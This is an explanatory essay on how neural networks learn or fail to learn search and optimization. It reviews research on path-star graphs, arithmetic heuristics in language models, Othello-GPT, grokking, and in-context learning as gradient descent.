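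In one of Frydenlund's failed experiments, the networks had to list the first node of every arm with the last node of the same arm before answering. They learned which nodes began and ended arms but usually couldn't match them up, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching them requires only following links, not choosing between routes. The path-star failure is therefore evidence that training can struggle to chain several steps together. It is much weaker evidence about whether training can produce a network that compares alternatives.

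### Paying for one part at a time

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on stars with two arms. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however many examples they used. Training the network to predict one extra node ahead raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. At test time, the network still produced one node at a time.

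The explanation uses a simplified transformer with two layers and a tiny star graph, where the correct path has only a start, a middle and an end node. To choose the middle node, layer 1 has to fetch the end node, and layer 2 has to find the node that leads to it. Under ordinary training, each layer's training signal depends on the other layer. The extra prediction is the end node itself, and the network reads it directly from layer 1, so layer 1 gets a training signal for fetching the end node even if layer 2 does nothing useful with it yet.

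In the earlier toy model, this would leave one missing part instead of two. The proof covers only the simplified network, but Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained on stars with five arms.

They also tried trees in which every node on the way to the goal branches. On these trees, ordinary training worked better with more data, though predicting extra nodes still helped in most settings. The branches remove the shortcut, but they also give the network practice at decisions both near and far from the goal, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

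Predicting seven nodes or symbols at a time helped more on some tasks than on others. It raised accuracy from 10% to 87% on puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula, but only from 60% to 65% on Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

Other training methods give similar help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that training a network to also predict its own next internal state gave success rates close to 100% on all the path-star graphs tested. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), Noci, Bachmann and colleagues let a network run several internal steps before choosing a symbol and trained each step to predict a later part of the answer. The network substantially outperformed ordinary language models on mazes and Sudoku.

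Researchers still disagree about how much next-symbol prediction contributes to the failure. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation under that objective, because a transformer can learn the solution when the objective changes. Frydenlund's results show that changing the training examples can also work. Both findings make sense if success depends on whether training rewards the intermediate steps, since either the objective or the examples can provide that reward.

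### Examples at every distance

Abulhair Saparov and colleagues studied more general graphs in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024). The links in these graphs are one-way and never form loops. Given a start and a goal, a small six-layer transformer had to output the next node on a path between them. The researchers measured difficulty by *lookahead*, roughly the number of links the network must follow before it can tell a right move from a wrong one.

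They compared three kinds of training data:

- **Ordinary random graphs.** Most needed a lookahead of only one or two, and lookaheads above six almost never occurred. A network trained on these did badly at longer lookaheads, including some that it had occasionally seen, such as five.
- **Stars.** The number and length of the arms varied. A network trained on these did reasonably well on the balanced graphs described below, but less well on ordinary random ones.
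- **Balanced graphs.** Every lookahead up to 20 was equally common, and the researchers added extra nodes and links so that simple heuristics, such as counting a node's links, wouldn't reveal the answer. A network trained on these was nearly perfect on all three kinds.

For each node, the successful network stores a list of other nodes reachable from it. If node 1's list includes 3 and node 3's list includes 5, a layer can merge them, adding 5 to node 1's list. The lists can double in size at every layer, so five merges can cover paths of up to 32 links. Saparov and colleagues traced these merges in the trained networks on 2,000 test inputs. They could explain almost all the answers this way and found no such pattern in an untrained network.

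This is closer to search than climbing a tree is, because the network also computes where the wrong moves lead and can then choose a neighbour from which the goal is reachable. But it evaluates each node only as leading to the goal or not. It also learned to look ahead only about as far as training required. When the training lookaheads stopped at 12, it could handle lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

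Saparov and colleagues' results on star graphs seem to conflict with those of Bachmann and Nagarajan. Frydenlund points out that Saparov and colleagues mixed arms of different lengths, which gave their network easier versions of the problem. Their transformer could also use information from every position in the input.

### Larger graphs and larger networks

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on balanced graphs, with 14 random starts for each maximum graph size and 236 million examples per run. As the maximum size increased, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero.

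Larger networks didn't solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, their loss plateaued sooner than that of small networks, but size had no clear effect on how long the plateau lasted. Expressing the links as sentences made little difference. When the network could write out its search, three or four layers were enough, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. The networks were tiny compared with language models, and according to the paper, much larger ones might behave differently.

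Proofs that training can succeed cover narrower cases. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies transformers that write out a path through a tree from the goal back to the root and then reverse it. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient flow can build a two-layer mechanism for depth-first search when the training examples have a special symmetry. But the proof keeps the first layer fixed, so it doesn't show that training could build both layers together.

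### Telling the causes apart

A network limited by its depth should fail beyond a certain distance, and adding layers should increase that distance. Ye and colleagues found this pattern in the simplified transformers they trained, which were reliable up to nine links with two layers and up to 27 with three. The tree-climbing network also has limited depth and can trace only five steps from the goal. It can extend its range by joining stretches of a path, but it relies partly on its dead-end heuristic for longer paths.

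When a network fails because it has learned a shortcut, different training data should fix the failure without any change to the network, as it did for Ye and colleagues. The causes can also interact: in their case, limited depth made the shortcut worth learning. Saparov's ordinary random graphs caused a similar problem, since looking one or two links ahead was nearly always enough. The cheese-seeking agent probably failed for the same reason, because heading for the top right had worked in training.

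A network can also succeed at a graph task without searching. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that transformers learned almost perfectly which nodes of a grid are connected, but generalised poorly on graphs made of separate chains. The paper suggests that a network can give each node of a grid a position in a simple internal space and read connections from those positions. A network that does this doesn't need to follow a path, and chains have no comparably simple layout.

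The path-star task is the clearest case of missing intermediate rewards. Asking for only the first move removed the shortcut but didn't help. Adding easier versions of that move helped.

The failure on larger graphs fits none of these explanations well. The networks had enough layers to merge long paths, the balanced data made known heuristics unhelpful, and short lookaheads provided easier problems to learn from first. Those easy problems may have become too rare. When the longest lookahead rises from 10 to 20, each lookahead's share of the examples falls from 10% to 5%. At some sizes, though, a few random initializations succeeded while others failed on the same kind of data. Training could therefore find the algorithm at those sizes, and at least some of the failed runs may have stopped on a long plateau that more training would have overcome.

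## Why do networks often settle for a bag of heuristics?

The networks that failed to learn the algorithm for path-star graphs did no better than guessing. But on tasks such as adding two numbers or working out a board position from a list of moves, a network can be right most of the time without learning the short, known algorithm, because narrow rules cover most cases.

Neither task requires search, since the network doesn't have to compare actions by their consequences. But both help show whether training combines narrow rules into a single algorithm. The rules might be steps towards that algorithm, the algorithm might develop separately and later replace them, or training might end with the rules still in place.

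### Subtraction by overlapping rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models add, subtract, multiply and divide pairs of whole numbers up to 300, focusing on Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B receives each of these numbers as a single token, so it doesn't get the separate digits that the school method uses.

A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the network produces its answer. Probes could read the right answer there only from about layer 16, halfway through the network. The researchers therefore examined individual neurons in the later layers. When one of these neurons fires, it raises or lowers the scores of particular outputs. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for the network to do the arithmetic.

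The researchers plotted how strongly each neuron fired for every pair of numbers. Most of the important ones followed a simple rule, such as:

- one of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain range;
- it leaves a certain remainder, as every even number does when divided by 2;
- its digits fit a pattern, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place;
- the two numbers are equal.

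An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule of this kind.

Their running example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron fires for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. It can't single out 158 alone, but several neurons with overlapping rules can. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third does the same for numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Of the 31 numbers that fit the first rule, only 158, 168 and 178 fit the second, and only 158 also fits the third. If each neuron adds one point to every number that fits its rule, 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two.

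To check that the network relies on these rules, the researchers switched off one type of neuron at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit that type's rule, and by less on other problems. It didn't collapse, partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

The problems the network got wrong matched slightly more of its neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules. But the neurons that matched the problems it got wrong gave the right answer less total support.

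Nikankin and colleagues then tracked the heuristics through the training of another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, using its published checkpoints. The final set of neurons took on their roles gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would keep their roles to the end of training supplied an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so there was no sign that the heuristics were replacing a separate mechanism or being replaced by one.

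In this model, the heuristics look like the end state. But the analysis began at step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest checkpoint that was good at arithmetic, so it leaves out the period when the ability first developed. The network could have memorised individual sums before it learned the rules.

### Addition by turning a dial

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), a later study, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It examines two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and finds that the models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines a position along a line with positions on four circles. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so 8, 68 and 158 share a position on the circle that repeats every 10.

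The researchers propose that the models add by rotating these circles, a method called the *Clock* algorithm. Adding 47 and 38 on a dial with ten marks means starting at 7 and turning eight marks, which leads to 5. On a dial with 100 marks, it means starting at 47 and turning 38 marks, which leads to 85. A slightly inaccurate reading of the larger dial might give 84 or 86, but the smaller dial shows that the last digit is 5.

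Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum and replacing its representation of the first number with the helix for a different number. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the correct answer to the new sum by 7.2. Substituting GPT-J's own representation of the new number raised it by 8.3, and a polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1.

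GPT-J seems to build the helix for the sum in layers 14 to 18 and turn it into an answer in layers 19 to 27. The activations of its important neurons rise and fall regularly with each number and with their sum, mostly with the same periods as the circles.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that favours results ending in 8 responds to one position on the ten-number circle. Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons in Llama3-8B's first layer that respond to features such as a final 8, and later neurons could combine these features. To some extent, the two studies describe the same kind of neuron, one by the problems that activate it and the other by the geometry of its input.

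The Clock and bag-of-heuristics accounts differ on whether the neurons share an intermediate result. In the Clock algorithm, the network computes the sum's position on the helix, and many later neurons use it. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron contributes its own rule without needing a shared result. The helix for the sum matches GPT-J's activations well, which favours a shared result, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the computation that builds it. They also say the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses, and their evidence for it was weaker in Llama3.1-8B.

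The helix study mainly explains addition. On three of five other tasks, including whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix captured less of what the network used than a general statistical fit did. A model could therefore have a partly unified method for addition and looser rules for other operations. The rules might even have been steps towards the Clock algorithm, if the neurons came first and training later organised them around a shared sum. The study examined finished models, so it can't show whether that happened.

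### A board rebuilt from local rules

In the board game Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the newly placed disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on lists of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. Its input never includes the board, but probes can read from its activations whether each square is empty, belongs to the player about to move, or belongs to the opponent. Editing those activations changes its predictions to match the edited board.

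*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, presents evidence that the network works out the position using many local rules, rather than replaying the game one move at a time as a simple program would. One rule is that if someone plays on A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule gives the wrong answer when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move. In those cases, the network doesn't get the squares right until later layers.

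Other neurons recognise the patterns that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 of these patterns. In just three layers, neurons that were each tied to a single move together recognised 75% of the patterns almost perfectly. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corner squares rarely become playable early in the game.

The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only the heuristic rules. The move it rates most likely is illegal in about 0.01% of cases, and a simple program wouldn't make that mistake.

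The network's design may explain this better than its training does. Commenters on the report pointed out that replaying a game can take up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is ready only in a late layer, after the layers that compute the current board. A transformer of this size may be unable to represent the step-by-step method, so the method's absence doesn't show that gradient descent failed to find it.

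Another commenter questioned the distinction between heuristics and algorithms. A program can check every square for a pattern with one short loop, but a network that checks them all at once needs separate machinery for each square, so its neurons would look like a pile of unrelated rules. If a short description could generate all those rules, the network would arguably be running an algorithm in parallel.

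### Do the rules add up to a world?

A collection of local rules can give good answers without forming the consistent world model that search would need. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tests for this consistency in worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. The *compression* test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The *distinction* test checks whether the network correctly identifies which continuations are possible in one state but not in another.

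Checking only whether a model's next move is legal can be very misleading. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, until the whole grid is full. A model that ignores the grid and picks columns at random still makes a legal choice in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan and tested two existing Othello networks. They then introduced detours by replacing some of a network's moves with other random legal moves.

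| Training data | Valid routes or games | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with detours at 10% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 96% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random routes | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Othello championship games | 100% | 0% | 27% | 5% |
| Random Othello games | 100% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The first network found the shortest route between 97% of new pairs of places, but a few detours made it fail. Even the network trained on random routes had an inconsistent map. When the researchers reconstructed Manhattan from its directions, the map had streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass over existing roads.

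By contrast, the Othello network trained on random games did almost perfectly. The interim report described this kind of network as a bag of heuristics, so local rules can together form a nearly consistent world model. Being made of heuristics therefore isn't enough to explain why a network's world model is inconsistent.

The training data seem to matter more. Random games and routes take a network into many states that good play or efficient driving would avoid, so training corrects rules that work only in common states. But the comparison between routes isn't perfectly controlled. The random-route network trained on 91 million sequences, the simulated-traffic network of the same size on 31 million, and the much smaller shortest-route network on 2.9 million.

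To search, a planner has to predict the results of moves it won't end up making, and a network trained only on efficient routes may get little practice at this. If its map contains streets that don't exist, a search for the shortest route will tend to choose them, as in the earlier example of walls with false gaps. A network could therefore perform very well in training without a world model that search could use.

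### A unified algorithm that replaces memory

Small networks trained on modular addition do end up with a compact algorithm. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, for example, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

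The researchers worked out the algorithm from the trained weights. The network turns each number into an angle, so a becomes wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two angles with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and a matching one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

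A single frequency can give neighbouring answers almost the same score. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The trained network mainly used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, while an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

Removing any one of these frequencies from the network's output noticeably hurt performance, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%.

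Nanda and colleagues used this discovery to follow the algorithm through training. At each stage, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using those frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it relied on them more and more, although its ordinary losses on the training pairs and the other pairs barely changed. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only in the third phase, when it lost the memorised answers.

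*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which stops the general one from performing well on new pairs until the interference fades. So the algorithm grew gradually, and the sudden improvement came mostly from the later removal of the memorised solution. There is no sign that the network built the algorithm out of its memorised answers. Memorised answers are also narrower than heuristics, since each covers only one pair, so this case doesn't show that training would also displace rules that work on new problems.

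### What made the algorithm win

By the end of the first phase, the loss on the training pairs was close to zero, so gradient starvation might have kept the algorithm from growing. Weight decay seems to have made it grow anyway, because the algorithm could produce the same answers with smaller weights.

Without weight decay, the network memorised the training pairs and showed no sign of developing the algorithm. With less weight decay, it took longer to generalise. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay in some runs, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never could.

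The share of the possible pairs used for training mattered too.

| Share of pairs used for training (modulus 113) | Result |
|---|---|
| 10% or 20% | No generalisation within 40,000 passes |
| 30% to 50% | Memorisation first, generalisation later |
| 60% or more | Generalisation almost immediately |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes an explanation based on efficiency. A memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours whichever needs less weight to get the same result. The memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra pair, while the generalising circuit needs the same amount however many pairs there are. The survey reports that this account correctly predicted that networks could also go back from generalising to memorising, and that researchers can induce or prevent grokking by changing the size of the starting weights.

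Experiments with other moduli only partly fit this explanation, because the number of examples alone doesn't predict whether a network will generalise. With a modulus of 53, 30% of the pairs is about 840, and the network generalised only when the researchers made weight decay five times as strong. With a modulus of 401, 30% is about 48,000 pairs, and the network generalised immediately. But when it trained on 5% of all the pairs, about 8,000, it memorised them and never generalised, even though it had twice as many examples as in the main experiment.

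Training also does not always find the same algorithm. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which some transformers learned the Clock algorithm for modular addition and others learned the Pizza algorithm.

Training can build a method for ordinary addition of longer numbers from separately useful parts, because getting one digit right lowers the loss even if the others are wrong. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on five-digit sums, using new random problems at every step so that it couldn't memorise them. Its loss fell in stages as it learned different digits of the answer at different times. *Clustering and Alignment* also cites a study that found separate streams of computation for different digits in transformers that do multi-digit addition. These parts are more like steps towards an algorithm than the memorised pairs are.

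### Why language models may stop earlier

Language models learn arithmetic under very different conditions from small modular-addition networks. A small network does one task and sees the same few thousand pairs thousands of times, while weight decay keeps penalising memorisation. A language model has billions of weights and many other things to learn. A few thousand neurons that implement rules about sums are only a small part of it, and once those rules give mostly right answers, a better method could reduce the loss only slightly. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that language models may overfit to simple strategies they learn early, and say it's unclear whether regularisation, such as weight decay, could change this.

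The modular network scores 113 possible answers and outputs the best, as any network that chooses among labels does. It doesn't predict what would follow from each answer, so this step is only a little like search. Still, its training shows that a unified computation can grow while another mechanism already handles the training examples. For search to grow in this way, it would have to do the same job as the heuristics with smaller weights. That is more plausible in a recurrent network, where repeating a rule adds less to the weights.

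Training also doesn't have to remove heuristics to produce search. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an online post, proposes that networks generalise by combining learned heuristics in new ways, with later layers using the outputs of earlier ones, and notes that this is compatible with some form of search. The Sokoban network, for example, plans whole routes by repeating local rules.

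## Can a transformer learn an optimizer one layer at a time?

The network that learned modular addition gets its answer from a single formula. Some transformers learn something closer to an optimizer, which starts with a poor answer and improves it layer by layer. Researchers found this while studying *in-context learning*, the ability of language models to learn a new task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights.

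In a very small version of the task, a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the number 3, and the network has to supply the missing output. If each output is the input times a fixed multiplier, the multiplier is 2 and the answer is 6. The multiplier may be −1 or 0.7 in the next prompt, so the network can't store it in its weights and has to work it out from the pairs. Finding the multiplier that best fits a set of pairs is a simple case of *linear regression*.

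### One layer, one step

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one attention layer can give an approximate answer by taking a step of gradient descent on the pairs. This step is separate from the gradient descent that trains the network. It adjusts the prediction as the network processes a single prompt, without changing the network's weights.

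Let w be the current guess at the multiplier. Its squared error on N pairs is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and the slope of this error is (1/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the final input, x_q, is then

w·x_q = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q).

An attention head can compute the right-hand side. It compares the current position with each of the others, multiplies each position's content by the result, and adds up the products. Here the comparison is xᵢ·x_q, the content is yᵢ, and the head's weights supply the factor η/N. Standard attention also converts the comparisons into positive numbers that add up to 1. The construction omits this conversion, which gives *linear attention*.

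If η = 0.2, then η/N is 0.1. For the prompt above, the comparisons are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. Multiplying them by the outputs 2 and 4 gives 6 and 24, which add up to 30, so the layer predicts 0.1 × 30 = 3. Gradient descent gives the same answer. The slope of the loss at w = 0 is −5, so one step moves w to 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the prediction is 1 × 3 = 3.

The layer also subtracts from each pair's output the part that the new w accounts for, which leaves the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2). A second layer with the same weights can then work on these pairs. It computes 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, which raises the prediction to 4.5.

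| Layers | Multiplier w | Prediction (correct answer 6) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 5.25 | 0.56 |

### Why a half-built optimizer helps

A layer that takes a smaller step still helps. In this prompt, a step of size η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 2.5η, so even η = 0.02 cuts the error from 6 to 5.7. If three layers take steps of different sizes, the final error is

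6(1 − 2.5η₁)(1 − 2.5η₂)(1 − 2.5η₃).

In the earlier toy model of search, the strengths of the parts multiplied, whereas here the fractions of the error that each layer leaves multiply. A layer with η = 0 leaves the error unchanged and doesn't make the other layers less effective. Training can therefore lower the loss immediately by strengthening any one layer.

A step can be too large, though. In this prompt, any η above 0.8 overshoots so far that the error grows. The right step size also depends on the prompt. If all the numbers in this one were ten times larger, a step with η = 0.2 would predict 3,000 when the correct answer is 60, so training has to find a step size that works well across the prompts it uses.

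Progress within a single layer can be less smooth, because the step size is the product of how strongly the layer compares inputs and how strongly it passes on outputs. As in the toy model, if both start close to zero, the gradient on each is small. This may explain why, with some random seeds, a layer with one attention head made almost no progress for a long time before its loss suddenly dropped to the level of one gradient step. Layers with two heads learned quickly and reliably.

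### What training finds

To see whether training finds this construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten pairs, where each input was a list of ten numbers and every prompt had new multipliers. The trained layer made almost identical predictions to a hand-built layer that used the best step size, and the two had the same loss. After correcting for scale, the researchers averaged the two sets of weights and got a layer that worked equally well.

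The trained layer also behaved like gradient descent in conditions it hadn't been trained on. The layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training. When the researchers applied the layer 50 times, reducing each update to 75% of its size, the loss kept falling as it did with repeated gradient descent steps.

Deeper networks did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. With lists of inputs, the error may be very sensitive to some combinations of multipliers and barely respond to others, so a step small enough for the sensitive ones makes little progress on the rest. The deeper networks behaved like a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps to even out these differences. Early in training, the networks' predictions aligned well with ordinary gradient descent, but by the end they aligned much better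 with GD++. Training seems to have built a basic optimizer first and then a faster one, which is the kind of progression that the gradual account of search requires.

But the researchers had made the task easier by putting each input and its output into a single token. When they used separate tokens, a two-layer network had to join each input to its output in the first layer before the second could take a gradient step, so neither layer was much use without the other. Training took about ten times as long, and performance jumped to the level of one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the jump, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests it had started joining the pairs.

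So this optimizer has a coordination problem at its first step, which training solved at this small scale. A language model might not have this problem, because the first part of the matching circuit that Singh and colleagues studied does the same joining and is useful for other reasons.

### From regression prompts to ordinary prediction

These networks were trained directly on regression prompts, whereas a language model only learns to predict the next token. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues came closer to language modelling by training transformers to predict the next item in generated sequences. In each sequence, a different hidden rule turns each item into the next. For example, the rule for the sequence 1, 2, 4 might be doubling. The neighbouring pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) are then examples of the rule, and the network has to apply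 it to 4.

The transformers learned to join neighbouring items in their first layer. When given items that were already joined, a single linear layer learned the one-step method almost exactly.

Stacking copies of the one-step layer gives a biased algorithm that is probably slower than ordinary gradient descent. This is because each position in a next-token predictor can use only earlier positions, so the first pairs are corrected using less data than the later ones. The researchers found a better method, which uses extra layers to transform the inputs so that a single step gets close to the best fit.

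Although they tuned this method for the best performance rather than to imitate the networks, six steps of it almost perfectly matched a linear network with six layers. Over the course of a sequence, the errors of standard transformers with three and seven layers also fell almost exactly as the method's errors did with three and seven steps. Probes could read the next item more accurately from later layers, as expected if each layer improves the prediction.

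The evidence for the deeper networks is less direct than for a single layer. The researchers reduced each head in a deep linear network from 3,200 numbers to 16 with almost no loss of performance, but they found the resulting formula hard to interpret as their optimizer. They relied instead on probes and on the networks' performance matching the optimizer's, but different algorithms could produce similar error curves.

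### When training provably gets there

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, on its linear regression data, a single linear attention layer reaches its lowest possible loss when its weights carry out one step of gradient descent. The proof doesn't show that training finds those weights, a gap that *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) also points out.

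Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved that training does reach the one-step method under certain conditions. They studied one linear layer that predicts the next item in a sequence. Their starting weights have a simple pattern, with one strength, a, for comparing items and another, b, for passing on their content. Training then changes a and b as if it were minimising

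(c₂ − c₁ab)² / (2c₁),

where the data determine the positive constants c₁ and c₂. If both constants are 1, this is exactly the toy model's loss with one part of search already in place and two still to build. The strengths grow until ab = c₂/c₁, which sets the step size.

The proof requires the first item of each sequence to come from a suitable distribution, such as independent random numbers with an average of zero. If every sequence starts with a list of ones, Zheng and colleagues prove that training doesn't produce ordinary gradient descent. Their simulations suggest that it produces a version that adjusts the step for different directions. In other simulations, they replaced the special starting weights with ordinary random ones and got results similar to those in the proof.

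Even when training reaches the one-step method, the method may predict poorly. If the first items come from a normal distribution, the predictions average only a fifth of the true values, however long the sequence is, because the step size is fixed. In a long sequence, the prediction for a coordinate that starts at x is about x²/(5σ²) times the true value, where σ is the standard deviation of the starting values. This is accurate only when x is about 2.2 standard deviations from zero, and most values are much closer to zero. When all the nonzero starting values have the same size, one step size works for all of them and the predictions become exact.

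### How many tasks it takes to generalize

A network trained on only a few multipliers can do better by memorising them. Suppose every training prompt uses either 2 or −1, with some noise in the outputs. Given the single pair (1, 1.7), a network that has memorised both options can infer that the multiplier is almost certainly 2. A general method, which assumes the multiplier could be any value near zero, would estimate about 1.4. But if a new prompt used 0.5, the memorising network would still choose between 2 and −1.

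*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of tasks, each of which was a list of eight multipliers. The prompts contained up to 16 noisy examples, which were new even when a task was repeated. The paper compared a standard eight-layer transformer with the best possible memorising method and the best possible general one.

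With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed almost exactly like the memorising method and did badly on new tasks. Further training on the same tasks brought it closer to memorising when there were 16,384 tasks or fewer, but closer to the general method when there were 32,768 or more, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. At 32,768 tasks, each task had appeared in about 3,900 training sequences, so the transformer had many chances to learn them individually.

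The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of multipliers per task doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. Weight decay lowered it, which is consistent with the modular addition experiments. Making a small transformer wider or deeper raised it, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more. Raventós and colleagues compared predictions without examining the mechanism, so their transformers may have reached the general solution by a method other than gradient descent.

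They also followed smaller transformers through training. Below the threshold, these networks moved first towards the general method and then towards memorising. The turning point came later when there were more tasks, and quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled the training needed to reach it. This is the reverse of the modular addition network, which memorised first. The networks that Singh and colleagues described in 2025 also matched examples in the prompt for a while before they came to rely on memory.

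The order can also be reversed in regression. When von Oswald and colleagues repeatedly trained a single transformer block on the same 8,192 prompts, its loss on new prompts first rose sharply, then suddenly fell almost to that of one gradient descent step. A plausible reason for the difference is that a network trained repeatedly on the same prompts can quickly memorise their answers, whereas the networks of Raventós and colleagues were given new examples every time and could memorise only the multipliers, which probably takes longer.

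An optimizer that develops during training may therefore disappear if the training tasks repeat often enough. So a network that doesn't search at the end of training could have searched earlier in training.

### Do ordinary language models do this?

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) objects that these results come from artificial tasks and are weak evidence about models trained on natural text. One of its weaker arguments is that almost all the entries in some of the construction's weight matrices are zero, more than 99.99% at the size of the language model LLaMA-7B, whereas LLaMA-7B's own matrices contain far fewer values close to zero. But the matrices for the same computation would have few zeros if a model stored its information in different internal directions, and a model could do the computation with only a small part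 of its weights.

Shen and colleagues also argue from the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result, but a language model's answers do depend on the order of the examples in its prompt. LLaMA-7B's answers varied more with the order of examples in the prompt than with their order in fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning used versions of gradient descent that process examples in sequence.

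This is good evidence against an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but weaker evidence against optimizers of this kind in general, because order can matter when each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Suppose the pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 4), which no single multiplier fits. If each pair's correction depends only on itself and any earlier pair, two layers of the construction predict about 5.2 for an input of 3, or about 5.3 if the two pairs swap places.

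In a more direct test, the researchers gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples of a text classification task, either in the prompt or as data for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed either the whole model or one matrix in a single layer. They compared the model's ten most likely tokens under each method. The results of prompting and fine-tuning matched less closely than the results of two prompts with the same examples in different orders. On one dataset of news articles, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

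So in-context learning in LLaMA-7B doesn't work like fine-tuning LLaMA-7B. But the construction keeps its small regression model in the network's activations, and changing one of LLaMA's own matrices is only a rough substitute for updating such a model. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test every possible set of weights, and they treat the question as open.

### An optimizer with a fixed objective

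Even if a transformer carries out gradient descent on its prompt, it can't switch to a different objective, because its weights compute only the step for squared error. In a training program, a programmer can choose the loss. If someone mistyped the pair (2, 4) as (2, 400), the transformer's first step would become about 80 times larger. A method that minimised the absolute error would take the same first step despite the typo, but no prompt can make the linear layer switch to that method.

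This makes the word "optimizer" less informative. Almost any computation minimises some function if we choose the function afterwards, so the word is most informative when the same process could also pursue other objectives.

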